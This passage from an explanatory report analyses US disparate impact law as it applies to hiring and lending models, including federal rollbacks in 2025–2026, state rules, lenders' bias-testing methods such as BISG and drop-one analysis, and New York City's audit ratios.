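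Even the Office of Legal Counsel would keep the provisions as a way of detecting hidden intent. In its view, an employer's refusal to adopt an alternative that works just as well and costs no more is good evidence of such intent. An employer with two equally good models would therefore still have a legal reason to prefer the one with the smaller gap, which is hard to reconcile with the Office's view that altering the racial balance is an unlawful purpose. The Office's standard would also reduce to zero the tolerance $\varepsilon$ used in a search for alternatives. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable, the employer would win.

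### Quotas, indirect methods and the Court's recent direction

*Inclusive Communities* (2015) recognized disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but also limited them. The Supreme Court warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions, because companies might adopt racial quotas to avoid it. It added that racial targets in court-ordered remedies could also raise constitutional questions, but it did not object to pursuing diversity by race-neutral means. A developer therefore takes more legal risk by forcing the adverse impact ratio up to 0.8 than by searching for a smaller gap at the same accuracy and accepting whatever gap remains, because the forced ratio works much more like a racial target.

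*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended the open consideration of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly." Virginia and 20 Other States (2023) argued in a brief supporting the Fairfax parents that this warning undercut the appeals court's reasoning. If the Supreme Court agreed, a developer who chose neutral inputs for their racial effect would be legally vulnerable. But Harvard's admissions officers could count an applicant's race in their favour, whereas a developer comparing race-blind models gives no weight to any individual's race. The decision also did not interpret Title VII.

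A voting rights case suggests that the Supreme Court may narrow disparate impact further. Congress had amended the Voting Rights Act to prohibit certain discriminatory results, but in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Supreme Court (2026) held that the provision imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Conservative Justices Extend ‘Colorblind Constitution’ Embrace* (2026) reports that in June an unsigned order in a related case referred to "our colorblind Constitution." The Office of Legal Counsel relies heavily on *Callais* to interpret Title VII. The comparison is imperfect because Title VII sets out the burdens of proof in more detail than the voting provision does, which leaves courts less room to reinterpret it.

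These constitutional arguments are mainly about race. The Office expressly excluded age discrimination from its opinion, reasoning that age is not a suspect category under the Constitution.

### Five corrections ranked by legal exposure

No court has ruled on the full range of methods for correcting a model. The ranking below is a judgement based on the statutes and cases, with the riskiest method first.

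| Correction | How the developer uses group labels | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Different cutoffs by group | To decide what score each applicant needs | Highest: Title VII forbids it in employment tests |
| The trait as an input | To calculate each applicant's score | High: two otherwise identical applicants can get different scores |
| Group-aware training | To set the model's weights | Moderate and unsettled |
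| Choosing among finished models | To compare total selections by group | Lower, if the choice comes before anyone applies |
| Changing the target or the data | To find the fault, though often not to fix it | Lowest |

The ban on different cutoffs applies even if an employer has a good reason for them. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, imagines a city that promotes firefighters using a written exam, which predicts success well only for white candidates, and a field test, which predicts it well only for the others. Weighting the exam at 75% for white candidates and 25% for everyone else might improve the predictions for both groups, but it would violate Title VII. Courts have made an exception for physical tests, allowing an employer to require 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women.

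If the city instead gave a machine learning model race as an input, the model might learn the same weights. Bent considers the legality of this unclear. One open question is whether such a model counts as an "employment related test" under the 1991 ban. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, compares adjustments of this kind to a point system. The resemblance is unfortunate for developers because, as Xiang and Raji note, the Supreme Court had rejected point systems in university admissions while still allowing race as one of many factors. Universities had responded by keeping their use of race vague, which a developer cannot easily do in code.

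Group-aware training keeps the protected trait out of the final decision, but the penalty in the training code is written evidence of the developer's purpose. The method can also change individual results for reasons unrelated to merit, as it did when it rewarded long hair. A man rejected because of his short hair would have a more sympathetic case than one who lost to a better-qualified applicant.

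When a developer chooses among finished models, each may be one it could have used anyway, and it needs group labels only to add up the results. Changing the target or the data is safer still, because the developer often has a reason unrelated to race. For example, collecting more records about a poorly represented group can make predictions more accurate. But someone who believes that any purpose of altering the racial balance is unlawful could still object to this correction if the developer gave no other reason for it in its emails.

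### Whether a correction needs a special defence

Legal scholars who defend such methods disagree about where the defence should begin. Bent treats a race-aware model as disparate treatment on its face and seeks to justify it under the affirmative-action cases. The Supreme Court allowed some voluntary, race-conscious plans by employers in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and approved a plan that considered sex in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later decisions may have fatally undercut both rulings. *Weber* and *Johnson* still bind lower courts until the Supreme Court overrules them, but a company that relies on them today takes a larger risk than it would have when Bent wrote.

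*Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) draws on cases about government contracting. Courts in those cases ask how much discrimination is attributable to the public body itself, and whether it has a strong basis in evidence for the design and size of its remedy. Ho and Xiang prefer this standard to the one for university admissions because it gives developers a reason to measure bias. Their choice still fits the law, because the Supreme Court has since ended the use of race for diversity in admissions but still accepts remedies for specific past discrimination.

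The contracting standard has drawbacks for a private company. Ho and Xiang acknowledge that their analysis applies mainly to government bodies. A company would also have to collect evidence of its own discrimination, which rejected applicants might obtain and use against it. A software vendor may have no past discrimination of its own to remedy if the bias in its data came from other employers.

In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim replied to Bent, Ho and Xiang that calling every correction affirmative action wrongly assumes that it discriminates against white people and needs special justification. Kim argues that many corrections are not discrimination. For example, an employer may lawfully try to attract a more diverse pool of applicants or remove an arbitrary barrier that keeps a group out. Kim takes the same view of fixing gaps in the data and reconsidering what a model should predict.

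Kim's argument depends partly on model multiplicity. Equally good models can accept different people, so there is no single "true" model from which a fairer one departs. In the earlier example of ten loan applicants, Model 2 rejects a man whom Model 1 would have approved. Kim's view implies that he has lost nothing he was entitled to, because the lender could just as well have built Model 2 in the first place.

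The New Haven firefighters in *Ricci* were not entitled to a promotion either, but they had taken the exam under rules that the city had announced, and the city changed course after it saw the results. Kim's point about the missing baseline is therefore convincing for a model that a company has not yet used. It is weaker when the company replaces a model already in operation and the people who lose can point to the scores they would have had.

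In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hellman argues that the law leaves room for using race in a model to make it more accurate. Kim quotes her observation that "the doctrine’s resistance to the use of racial classifications is not categorical." Government bodies collect demographic data and police circulate descriptions of suspects that include race, usually without legal challenge. But neither example involves ranking people who compete for a job or a loan, so they are better support for testing a model by group than for giving it each applicant's race.

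Kim's approach applies to the corrections at the bottom of the ranking, which treat no applicant differently because of race. A company that uses different cutoffs for different groups, or the protected trait as an input, still needs the kind of justification that Bent or Ho and Xiang propose. That justification has become weaker since 2023, so companies have more reason to choose methods that do not need it.

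### Two principles behind the dispute

Legal scholars often trace the disagreement to two views of what discrimination law is for. According to the anticlassification principle, the law should protect individuals from being sorted by race or sex, whichever group benefits. According to the antisubordination principle, it should prevent practices that keep a group disadvantaged, so classifying people to undo a disadvantage is different from classifying them to preserve it. Title VII reflects anticlassification in its ban on race-adjusted test scores and antisubordination in its disparate impact provisions.

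Anticlassification supports blindness and counterfactual invariance, because both are meant to give an applicant the same result regardless of group. It gives a developer no reason to equalize selection rates, although a large gap may still be evidence of hidden intent to discriminate. Antisubordination supports the adverse impact ratio, demographic parity and the search for a less discriminatory alternative. It also supports equal true positive rates, since a model that rejects a larger share of qualified people in a disadvantaged group helps keep that group disadvantaged.

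Calibration does not clearly belong to either principle. It seems like equal treatment of individuals because a score means the same thing for everyone, but in the example of drivers with red cars, the insurer could correct the miscalibrated premiums only by using race. Equalized odds has a similar problem, because the method Hardt and colleagues proposed for achieving it adjusts a model's decisions according to each person's group. A strict believer in anticlassification would therefore have to accept unequal errors that the developer knows how to fix.

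The most plausible compromise is to use group labels when comparing models but not when making decisions about individuals. Some opponents of disparate impact liability still object to companies looking at racial outcomes at all, and some supporters will think that a model that doesn't use group labels leaves too much of the disparity in place.

### Federal agencies since 2025

President Trump sided with anticlassification in April 2025, when he issued Executive Order 14281. The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible," on the ground that such liability all but requires businesses to engage in racial balancing. About a month later, the EEOC dropped its pending disparate impact cases and cut funding to state agencies that brought similar claims, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026).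 DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* reports that, from September 30, 2025, the EEOC would no longer investigate complaints based solely on disparate impact.

Agencies had the most power to act under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organizations that receive federal money. The statute prohibits only intentional discrimination, and agencies had extended it to disparate impact by regulation, so they could also withdraw the extension. The Justice Department did so in December 2025. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department followed in July 2026, with immediate effect and no public comment. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) reports that the health department also issued a final rule in 2026. The Supreme Court had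 held in 2001 that private individuals could not sue to enforce the disparate impact regulations, so Title VI now gives vendors of school or hospital software little legal reason to compare results by race.

In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) renounced disparate impact claims in every context. Its *Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* also concludes that the agency's general power over unfair business practices does not cover discrimination. The FTC will still bring disparate treatment claims against lenders, and says it can examine whether a neutral policy hides discriminatory intent. The statement does not bind the public or override other laws.

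The FTC also criticized a common method of estimating people's race from their surnames and addresses, and listed the four-fifths rule and Fisher's exact test among other "suspect methodologies." If an agency distrusts these methods, a company will struggle to show it had good evidence for a correction.

### What agencies cannot change

Whether disparate impact liability survives an agency's withdrawal depends on where it came from.

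| Law | Source of disparate impact liability | Recent federal action | Private lawsuits over impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | The statute, since 1991 | EEOC stopped enforcement | Still available |
| Fair Housing Act | The Supreme Court's 2015 interpretation of the statute | HUD proposed deleting its regulations | Still available |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Mainly a regulation | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ended it in April 2026 | For courts to decide |
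| Title VI | Agency regulations | Several agencies rescinded them | Not available since 2001 |
| State civil rights laws | State statutes, regulations and court decisions | None that changes state law | Depends on the state |

Only Congress can repeal Title VII's provisions, and only the courts can hold them unconstitutional. An applicant must file a complaint with the EEOC before suing an employer, but can still sue if the agency refuses to investigate. The lawsuit then costs more, because the applicant has to obtain the employer's data without the agency's help. A later administration could also reverse the agencies' policies, which matters to a company whose model may remain in use for years.

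In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states defended disparate impact liability in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that it is constitutional and that the President and federal agencies "cannot rewrite laws passed by Congress." They also recommend that organizations collect data to check that their practices are fair. The guidance creates no new obligations, and a court would treat it as the view of officials who enforce antidiscrimination laws, but it shows companies that those officials intend to keep enforcing them.

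A company therefore faces legal risk whether or not it corrects a disparity. A federal agency might treat the correction as evidence of discrimination, while a state or a rejected applicant might treat the lack of one the same way. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion has made it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for disparate impact. An employer that stops testing creates fewer documents about race, but it may learn of a disparity only when someone sues.

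### Selling one model in Texas and New Jersey

Texas and New Jersey have taken opposite approaches. Texas's AI law prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class." The National Law Review notes that, under the law, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate that intent. However, the state's older employment statute still provides for disparate impact claims, and federal law also applies to Texas employers.

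New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025. They cover employment, housing, lending, contracting and places open to the public, according to *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules*, from the New Jersey Attorney General's Office. Mondaq's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules* notes that they explain how the analysis applies to automated hiring tools such as résumé screening and facial analysis. The state says the rules codify existing law and create no additional liability, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. From January 2027, Illinois employers will violate state law if they use criteria that have a discriminatory effect, regardless of intent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The State of Employment Law* (2026).

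A hiring vendor concerned only with Texas's AI law would maximize accuracy, keep protected traits out of the inputs and avoid obvious proxies. It would have little reason to measure selection rates. A vendor concerned only with New Jersey's rules would measure selection rates and look for the smallest gap that still met the employer's needs.

One model could reasonably satisfy both states. The vendor would consider only models that do not use the protected trait, find those whose accuracy it cannot distinguish from the best, and choose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates. It would choose before scoring any applicant, apply the same cutoff to everyone, and record the business reasons for the target and the inputs. Someone in Texas could still argue that the vendor intended to discriminate against the group with the higher selection rate. But the Texas law requires an intent to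 discriminate *unlawfully*, so the argument would depend on the same unsettled questions about *Feeney* and *Ricci*.

A vendor might sell New Jersey employers the model with the smaller disparity and Texas employers a slightly more accurate one. Applicants rejected in Texas could then sue those employers under Title VII and cite the New Jersey model as the less discriminatory alternative.

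## Lending: what decades of supervision made lenders measure

Hiring vendors mostly face lawsuits and investigations that begin with a complaint, but American lenders also face examiners, who inspect their models whether or not anyone has complained. Lenders have tested statistical models for discrimination for decades, probably longer than any other industry, according to *The Fair Lending Model*, which draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, consultants and regulators.

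### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to prohibit credit discrimination based on sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. The Act applies to all kinds of credit, including mortgages, car loans, credit cards and business loans. It covers institutions that lend directly to consumers but not companies that only sell credit scores.

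The Federal Reserve Board wrote Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules under the Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took it over in 2011. The Act never mentions disparate impact, but in 1977 the Board added a statement to the regulation that Congress had intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs*. That statement stayed in place until 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and others challenge its removal in *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which points out that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. Those rejections are only modest support for the effects test, because bills fail for many reasons.

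A lender needs to know applicants' race to test for racial disparities. Mortgage lenders have this information for applicants who choose to disclose it. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) write in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that the law prohibits lenders from collecting it for other loans, while *The Fair Lending Model* describes collection as an option that lenders rarely use. The accounts differ because Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race or sex but makes an exception for a self-test, in which a lender checks its own compliance. Most lenders avoid asking and estimate race instead.

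### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The CFPB described it in a 2014 paper, which many lenders took as tacit permission to use it. BISG starts with the racial makeup of people who share the applicant's surname, then adjusts for where the applicant lives. For race $r$, surname $s$ and area $a$, the estimate is

$$\Pr(r\mid s,a)=\frac{\Pr(r\mid s)\,\Pr(a\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}\Pr(r'\mid s)\,\Pr(a\mid r')}.$$

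Here $\Pr(a\mid r)$ is the share of all members of group $r$ who live in area $a$. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where they live.

Suppose, with only two groups for simplicity, that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's area is home to 5 of every 100,000 Black people in the country and 1 of every 100,000 white people. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is

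$$\frac{0.4\times5}{0.4\times5+0.6\times1}\approx 77\%.$$

If the same applicant lived in an area with 1 of every 100,000 Black people and 4 of every 100,000 white people, the estimate would be 14%.

Even accurate estimates of the probability that each applicant is Black can produce a wrong estimate of the racial disparity in approvals. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants with an 80% estimated probability of being Black and 1,000 with a 20% probability. It approves 540 of the first group and 660 of the second. If the probabilities are right, 1,000 of the 2,000 applicants are Black and 1,000 are white, but the lender does not know which.

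It can estimate approval rates by counting each person as 80% a member of the likelier group, Black or white, and 20% a member of the other, or by assigning each person entirely to the likelier group. The table compares these estimates with two possible sets of true approval rates, both consistent with the lender's records.

| | Black approval rate | White approval rate | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
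| Estimate using probabilities | 56.4% | 63.6% | 0.89 |
| Estimate using the likelier group | 54% | 66% | 0.82 |
| Truth, if approval depends only on race | 50% | 70% | 0.71 |
| Truth, if approval depends only on which set a person is in | 56.4% | 63.6% | 0.89 |

In the first case, the lender actually fails the four-fifths rule, but both estimates show it passing because they mix white applicants into the Black group and Black applicants into the white group, which pulls the two rates together. In the second, living in a mostly Black area lowers everyone's chances equally, so the estimate using probabilities is exactly right and the other exaggerates the gap. The lender cannot tell from its own records which case applies. Coots and colleagues cite research suggesting that studies using estimated race may significantly understate racial disparities.

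Regulators' acceptance of BISG also gives lenders a reason not to collect better data. A lender that asks applicants for their race takes on a legal duty to test for discrimination and may discover a larger gap than its estimates showed.

### What lenders test

*The Fair Lending Model* is based on interviews with 35 practitioners, out of more than 100 contacted, from dozens of organizations. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a unit responsible for fair lending. Lenders usually sort their models by risk, and models that approve applicants or set prices get the most scrutiny.

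The first check is for disparate treatment. Staff review whether each input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, then test whether any correlates strongly with a protected trait. A former regulator described lenders that ban inputs on a red list, analyse those on a yellow list further and regard those on a green list as easy to defend. Like HUD's 2019 housing proposal, this check can miss weak proxies that together predict a protected trait.

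High-risk models then go through a disparate impact review. For approvals, lenders calculate the adverse impact ratio. *Algorithmic UDAP* notes that some commentators on lending treat a ratio below 0.90 as practically significant, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule. For scores, lenders use the standardized mean difference,

$$\text{SMD}=\frac{\bar S_B-\bar S_A}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar S_A$ and $\bar S_B$ are the groups' average scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. The lender with two accurate scores gives group A an average of 0.8 and group B an average of 0.6. The standard deviation is about 0.245, so the SMD is about −0.82. Unlike the adverse impact ratio, the SMD doesn't depend on a cutoff, so a lender cannot improve it by choosing a convenient one.

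One lender instead checks whether its model predicts a wider gap between Black and white borrowers' default rates than the gap in past data. If not, the lender considers the model low-risk. The lender with two scores would pass this check, because its average predictions match the groups' actual repayment rates of 80% and 60%. Yet it approves 90% of the good borrowers in group A and only 60% of those in group B. A lender that relies on this check accepts the difference in default rates as a justification for the disparity, without testing whether a better model could find more of the good borrowers.

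Another lender often runs no statistical tests on ordinary models that use standard credit data. A lawyer there explained that the staff were not sure what they would change if they found a disparity.

Most testing covers only race and sex, although the Act protects several other traits. An engineer said that firms had little interest in testing for the others because regulators seemed satisfied. Lenders also have no established way to estimate some of those traits, such as disability. Testing for more groups makes it harder to choose a model, because a change that narrows one gap may widen another.

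### Dropping inputs and generating models

When a model shows a disparity, most lenders in the study use "drop-one" analysis. They remove one input, retrain the model, measure the result, then repeat for each of the other inputs. The method is easy to run and to explain to an examiner, but it works poorly when inputs overlap. In the earlier example of 25 weak proxies, the full set identifies a person's group about 85% of the time, and removing any one proxy lowers that only to about 84%. Drop-one analysis would identify no input worth removing, even if the proxies together caused the whole disparity.

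A few lenders instead choose the fairest of thousands of models within the 1–2% tolerance mentioned earlier. One engineer said the firm's lawyers accepted this approach because it used group data only to compare models after training. Another firm used adversarial networks. This technique typically trains one model to make predictions and a second to guess the protected trait from those predictions, and penalizes the first when the second guesses correctly. The engineer found this technique much more effective than drop-one analysis, but it carries more legal risk because the trait influences the model's training.

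Lenders stick to older methods largely because they fear disparate treatment claims. At many lenders, the people who build models cannot see group data or even the results of fairness tests. The testers tell them to change a model without telling them what is wrong with it. One engineer left a company partly because of this separation. Some lenders now let a single team build the most accurate model first and then test it for disparities.

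At one lender, developers can measure disparities with an automatic tool that hides each applicant's race, but only a limited number of times. The limit stops them from working out applicants' race from the results. A developer who approved one more applicant and saw the gap narrow would learn that the applicant belonged to the disadvantaged group, and 150 runs could reveal a great deal. Although the lender did not mention it, the limit also makes it harder to try many models and report the one whose gap looks small by chance.

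When the testers find a better model, executives usually decide whether to adopt it. Several lenders would not accept any loss of performance. One consultant recalled modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in the AUC as meaningful. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random borrower who repays above a random one who defaults, so a change that small is negligible. Another consultant pointed out that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as conditions change before they retrain it. A lender that tolerates such a decline for convenience will struggle to argue that a smaller one is unacceptable when it reduces a disparity.

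### Examinations and lawsuits

Interviewees said that examinations influenced their work more than lawsuits did. A lawyer said the lender went through fair lending exams "all the time" and documented its searches for alternatives mainly to avoid an unpleasant exam. A consultant said of lenders in general, "They do it because they're afraid of regulation." Another, who worked in insurance, had not seen regular bias testing there and did not expect companies to start without a legal requirement.

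A refused applicant sees one decision and rarely learns how the model works, while an examiner can ask for the model, the test results and the alternatives the lender rejected. The prospect of an examination encourages paperwork. Several interviewees described memos written to justify a disparity to examiners, and one engineer distinguished between wanting to demonstrate an effort and wanting to find a better model.

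The interviews are weaker evidence that supervision caused the testing. The researchers recruited people through their own networks and did not interview anyone from a small lender or a state regulator. They relied on participants' accounts of their employers' motives, and people who work in compliance may overestimate the influence of regulators. The study had no comparison group of similar lenders that examiners did not visit. Banks also differ from most technology companies in other ways that make testing easier, such as long experience with statistical models and detailed records of who repaid. Still, lawyers, engineers and consultants independently gave similar accounts, and many of them had little reason to exaggerate the regulators' influence.

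### Upstart and the limits of accuracy

Upstart's lending model received an unusually public examination. In 2020 the company agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor the model independently. The monitor's search over subsets of inputs, described earlier, was far more thorough than drop-one analysis. A model with 25 inputs has more than 33 million possible subsets, and drop-one analysis tests only 25 of them.

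Upstart objected to the monitor's standard, which accepted any alternative model whose score fell within the statistical uncertainty around the original's. In a separate study, Coots and colleagues used a fintech lender's data to build a model with an AUC of 0.665 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.662 to 0.669. An alternative that scored 0.662 would be acceptable under the monitor's standard, but a lender that tolerates no drop in AUC would reject it.

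Upstart's objection has some merit, because the width of a confidence interval depends on how many loans the tester has, not on how much accuracy the business needs. With a hundredth as many loans, the interval would be about ten times as wide, and an alternative scoring about 0.63 could qualify. A difference too small for a test to detect may also cost a lender money across many loans. But a lender that insists on its original model should be able to estimate that cost. Some lenders in the interview study did so by forecasting their losses in dollars, which both sides can debate more usefully than a difference in AUC.

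### Testing prices against returns

Approval rates don't measure what borrowers pay. Coots and colleagues audited a large American fintech platform by comparing its profits on loans to different groups. If a lender prices loans accurately for risk, it should earn about the same return from every group. An unusually high or low return suggests that a group pays too much or too little for its risk.

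This test can contradict the adverse impact ratio. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants from group A and 60% from group B, for a ratio of 0.75. It makes one-year loans at 20% interest, expects 10% of borrowers in each group to default, and recovers nothing from those who do. Its expected return is $0.90\times1.20-1=8\%$. If 12% of group B borrowers default instead, the lender earns only $0.88\times1.20-1=5.6\%$ from them. The ratio is evidence that the lender is too strict with group B, but the lower return is evidence that it charges them too little. Both can be true because the ratio includes refused applicants, while returns come only from funded loans.

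The audit covered 79,251 three-year personal loans the platform made in 2019. An automated system had approved and priced all of them without using race or gender. The researchers estimated race with BISG and gender from first names, then calculated the annual return on each group's loans.

| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
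| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

By this measure, the platform's pricing favoured Black borrowers and men, and women paid too much for their risk.

The researchers considered other explanations for the gaps. A lender might accept lower returns from safer borrowers, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, and the lender had set higher target returns for them. These borrowers might also have been better at turning down expensive offers. To check, the researchers used data on later applicants to estimate what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the first loan they requested, and the gaps remained.

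The most likely cause was a lack of calibration. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a model on the same inputs. Without data on race or gender, the model underestimated the risk of default for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. The platform's prices showed the same pattern. Among people who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

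Adding race and gender to the model corrected the calibration but barely changed its overall accuracy, raising the AUC from 0.665 to 0.667. A developer who watched only the AUC could therefore miss an error that affected every member of a group. The correction would lower the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points. A lender trying to improve its adverse impact ratio for Black applicants would instead try to raise their approval rate relative to other applicants'.

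The legal case for the returns test is that courts have accepted creditworthiness as a justification for disparities in credit but have rejected "market forces." The test would catch a lender that charged women more because they were less likely to shop around, since the lender would earn higher returns from them. However, it cannot replace a test of approvals, because it would miss a lender that turned away qualified Black applicants at random and priced its loans accurately.

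The audit covers one lender, and its racial categories are estimates. The borrowers repaid these loans during the pandemic, which may have affected groups differently in ways no lender could have predicted in 2019. The finding for Black borrowers is more credible because other researchers have found that ordinary credit scores err in the same direction.

### Unfairness under consumer-protection law

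Federal and state laws also prohibit unfair and deceptive business practices. Under the federal standard, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. *Algorithmic UDAP* compares this standard and disparate impact as rules for choosing models.

In a disparate impact case, an alternative model must perform nearly as well as the original, however much it reduces the disparity. An unfairness case weighs the loss against the reduction. Let $a_0$ and $d_0$ be the original model's accuracy and its gap in approval rates, and let $a$ and $d$ be the alternative's. The two rules are roughly

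$$a_0-a\le\varepsilon\quad\text{(disparate impact)},\qquad a_0-a\le c\,(d_0-d)\quad\text{(unfairness)},$$

and under either one the alternative must have a smaller gap. The constant $c$ is the amount of accuracy worth giving up to narrow the gap by one point. No law sets it, so the researchers tried 1, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.25, an alternative must narrow the gap by four points for each point of accuracy it loses.

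The lender with two scores can use a lottery to narrow its gap from 40 to about 18 percentage points, but this lowers accuracy by 4.4 points. A two-point tolerance rules this out. The unfairness rule allows it even at $c=0.25$, because the gap narrows by almost five points for each point of accuracy lost.

The researchers trained between 250 and 464 models on each of three public data sets, including one of Boston-area mortgage applications. Each rule accepted some models that the other rejected. On the Adult income data, one model narrowed the gap by only 0.75 points and lost less than one point of accuracy. It met a lenient disparate impact tolerance but failed the unfairness rule at every value of $c$. On the German Credit data, some models almost eliminated the gap but lost about 4.5% of accuracy, which only the unfairness rule could accept.

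The formula is one interpretation of a vague standard, as the researchers acknowledge. It counts only accuracy as a benefit. If a court also counted lower prices or faster decisions, almost any profitable model might pass.

Federal agencies now have little interest in treating discrimination as an unfair practice. The CFPB told its examiners to do so in 2022, but a federal court struck down that guidance in 2023 and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. The FTC has since rejected the theory too. State laws are more promising. Every state has a statute of this kind, and consumers can generally sue under it, although seven states exempt most lenders.

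### The April 2026 rule

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective July 21. The agency received about 64,500 comments, and most commenters opposed the change, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The CFPB reasoned that the best reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's text does not permit disparate impact claims, and that it therefore did not need to consider the Act's purpose.

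The regulation still covers some proxies. A neutral criterion violates it if the criterion functions as a proxy for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied it with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of that trait. A strong correlation with race does not violate the regulation by itself, though it could be evidence of intent if the input had no clear connection to repayment. Lenders have good reason to keep reviewing their inputs and recording a credit-related purpose for each one, but the regulation gives them no reason to calculate an adverse impact ratio.

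The word "advantaging" could also create legal risk for a lender that tries to reduce a disparity. If the lender replaced an input to approve more Black applicants, someone could argue that the new input was a proxy intended to advantage them. The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lenders use to reach groups with poor access to credit. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes.

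The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants to statements, so it no longer covers practices such as the location of branches. Because the Act has a five-year limitation period, a future administration could examine how lenders behaved while the rule was in force. The law firm Venable, in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), considers it unlikely that regulators would punish unintentional disparities from that period, but warns that they might look more closely at lenders' controls.

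The Fair Housing Act does not cover lending outside housing, so courts will have to decide whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself allows disparate impact claims. Venable notes that no federal appeals court appears to have decided the question, although one assumed in 2005 that such claims were available.

### Lawsuits and early signs of change

Opponents have filed at least two lawsuits against the rule. NFHA, another nonprofit and two fair lending consultancies filed the first in Washington, D.C., on May 27. They argue that the CFPB misread the Act, ignored evidence and allowed only 32 days for comments, and that its acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).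 They challenge the same three parts of the rule. If a court struck down the rule only for faulty procedure, the old wording would return, but lenders still wouldn't know whether the Act itself covers disparate impact.

The Mortgage Bankers Association is asking a federal court to block New Jersey's disparate impact rule, arguing that it forces lenders to make race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

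There is little public evidence that lenders have changed their testing. BLDS and SolasAI, the two consultancies in the first lawsuit, say they have lost work because lenders now want fewer fair lending services or none. They know their own sales, but to sue they also need to show that the rule harmed them. A lender that stopped hiring consultants could have moved the work in-house. Venable, a law firm, forecast that some lenders outside housing would cut back on formal testing, partly to avoid creating documents that either side could use against them.

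The rule may also have had less effect than the change in examinations that preceded it. By spring 2026 the CFPB had told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision. If examinations drove lenders' testing as much as the interviewees believed, the decline in testing should have begun before July and be largest among credit card and car lenders. Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact lawsuits, so a similar decline among them would suggest that the threat of litigation had never mattered much.

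## Hiring, advertising and insurance: three sector rules and their measures

In hiring, housing advertising and life insurance, public bodies have specified what a company should calculate, whereas lenders worked out their own fairness tests and showed the results to examiners. New York City requires employers to publish ratios of selection rates. The Justice Department and Meta agreed on how far the audience for a housing advertisement could differ from the people eligible to see it. Colorado drafted a test of whether life insurers treat racial groups differently after accounting for ordinary risk factors.

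### New York's impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen candidates in the city with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, says enforcement began on July 5, 2023.

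The auditor calculates an "impact ratio," which is an adverse impact ratio with the most successful group always in the denominator. If a tool selects people, and $s_g$ is the selection rate of group $g$, the group's ratio is

$$\text{IR}_g=\frac{s_g}{\max_h s_h}.$$

Many tools only produce scores. For these, the city uses a "scoring rate," the share of a group that scores above the median $m$ of everyone in the sample:

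$$r_g=\Pr(S>m\mid G=g),\qquad \text{IR}_g=\frac{r_g}{\max_h r_h}.$$

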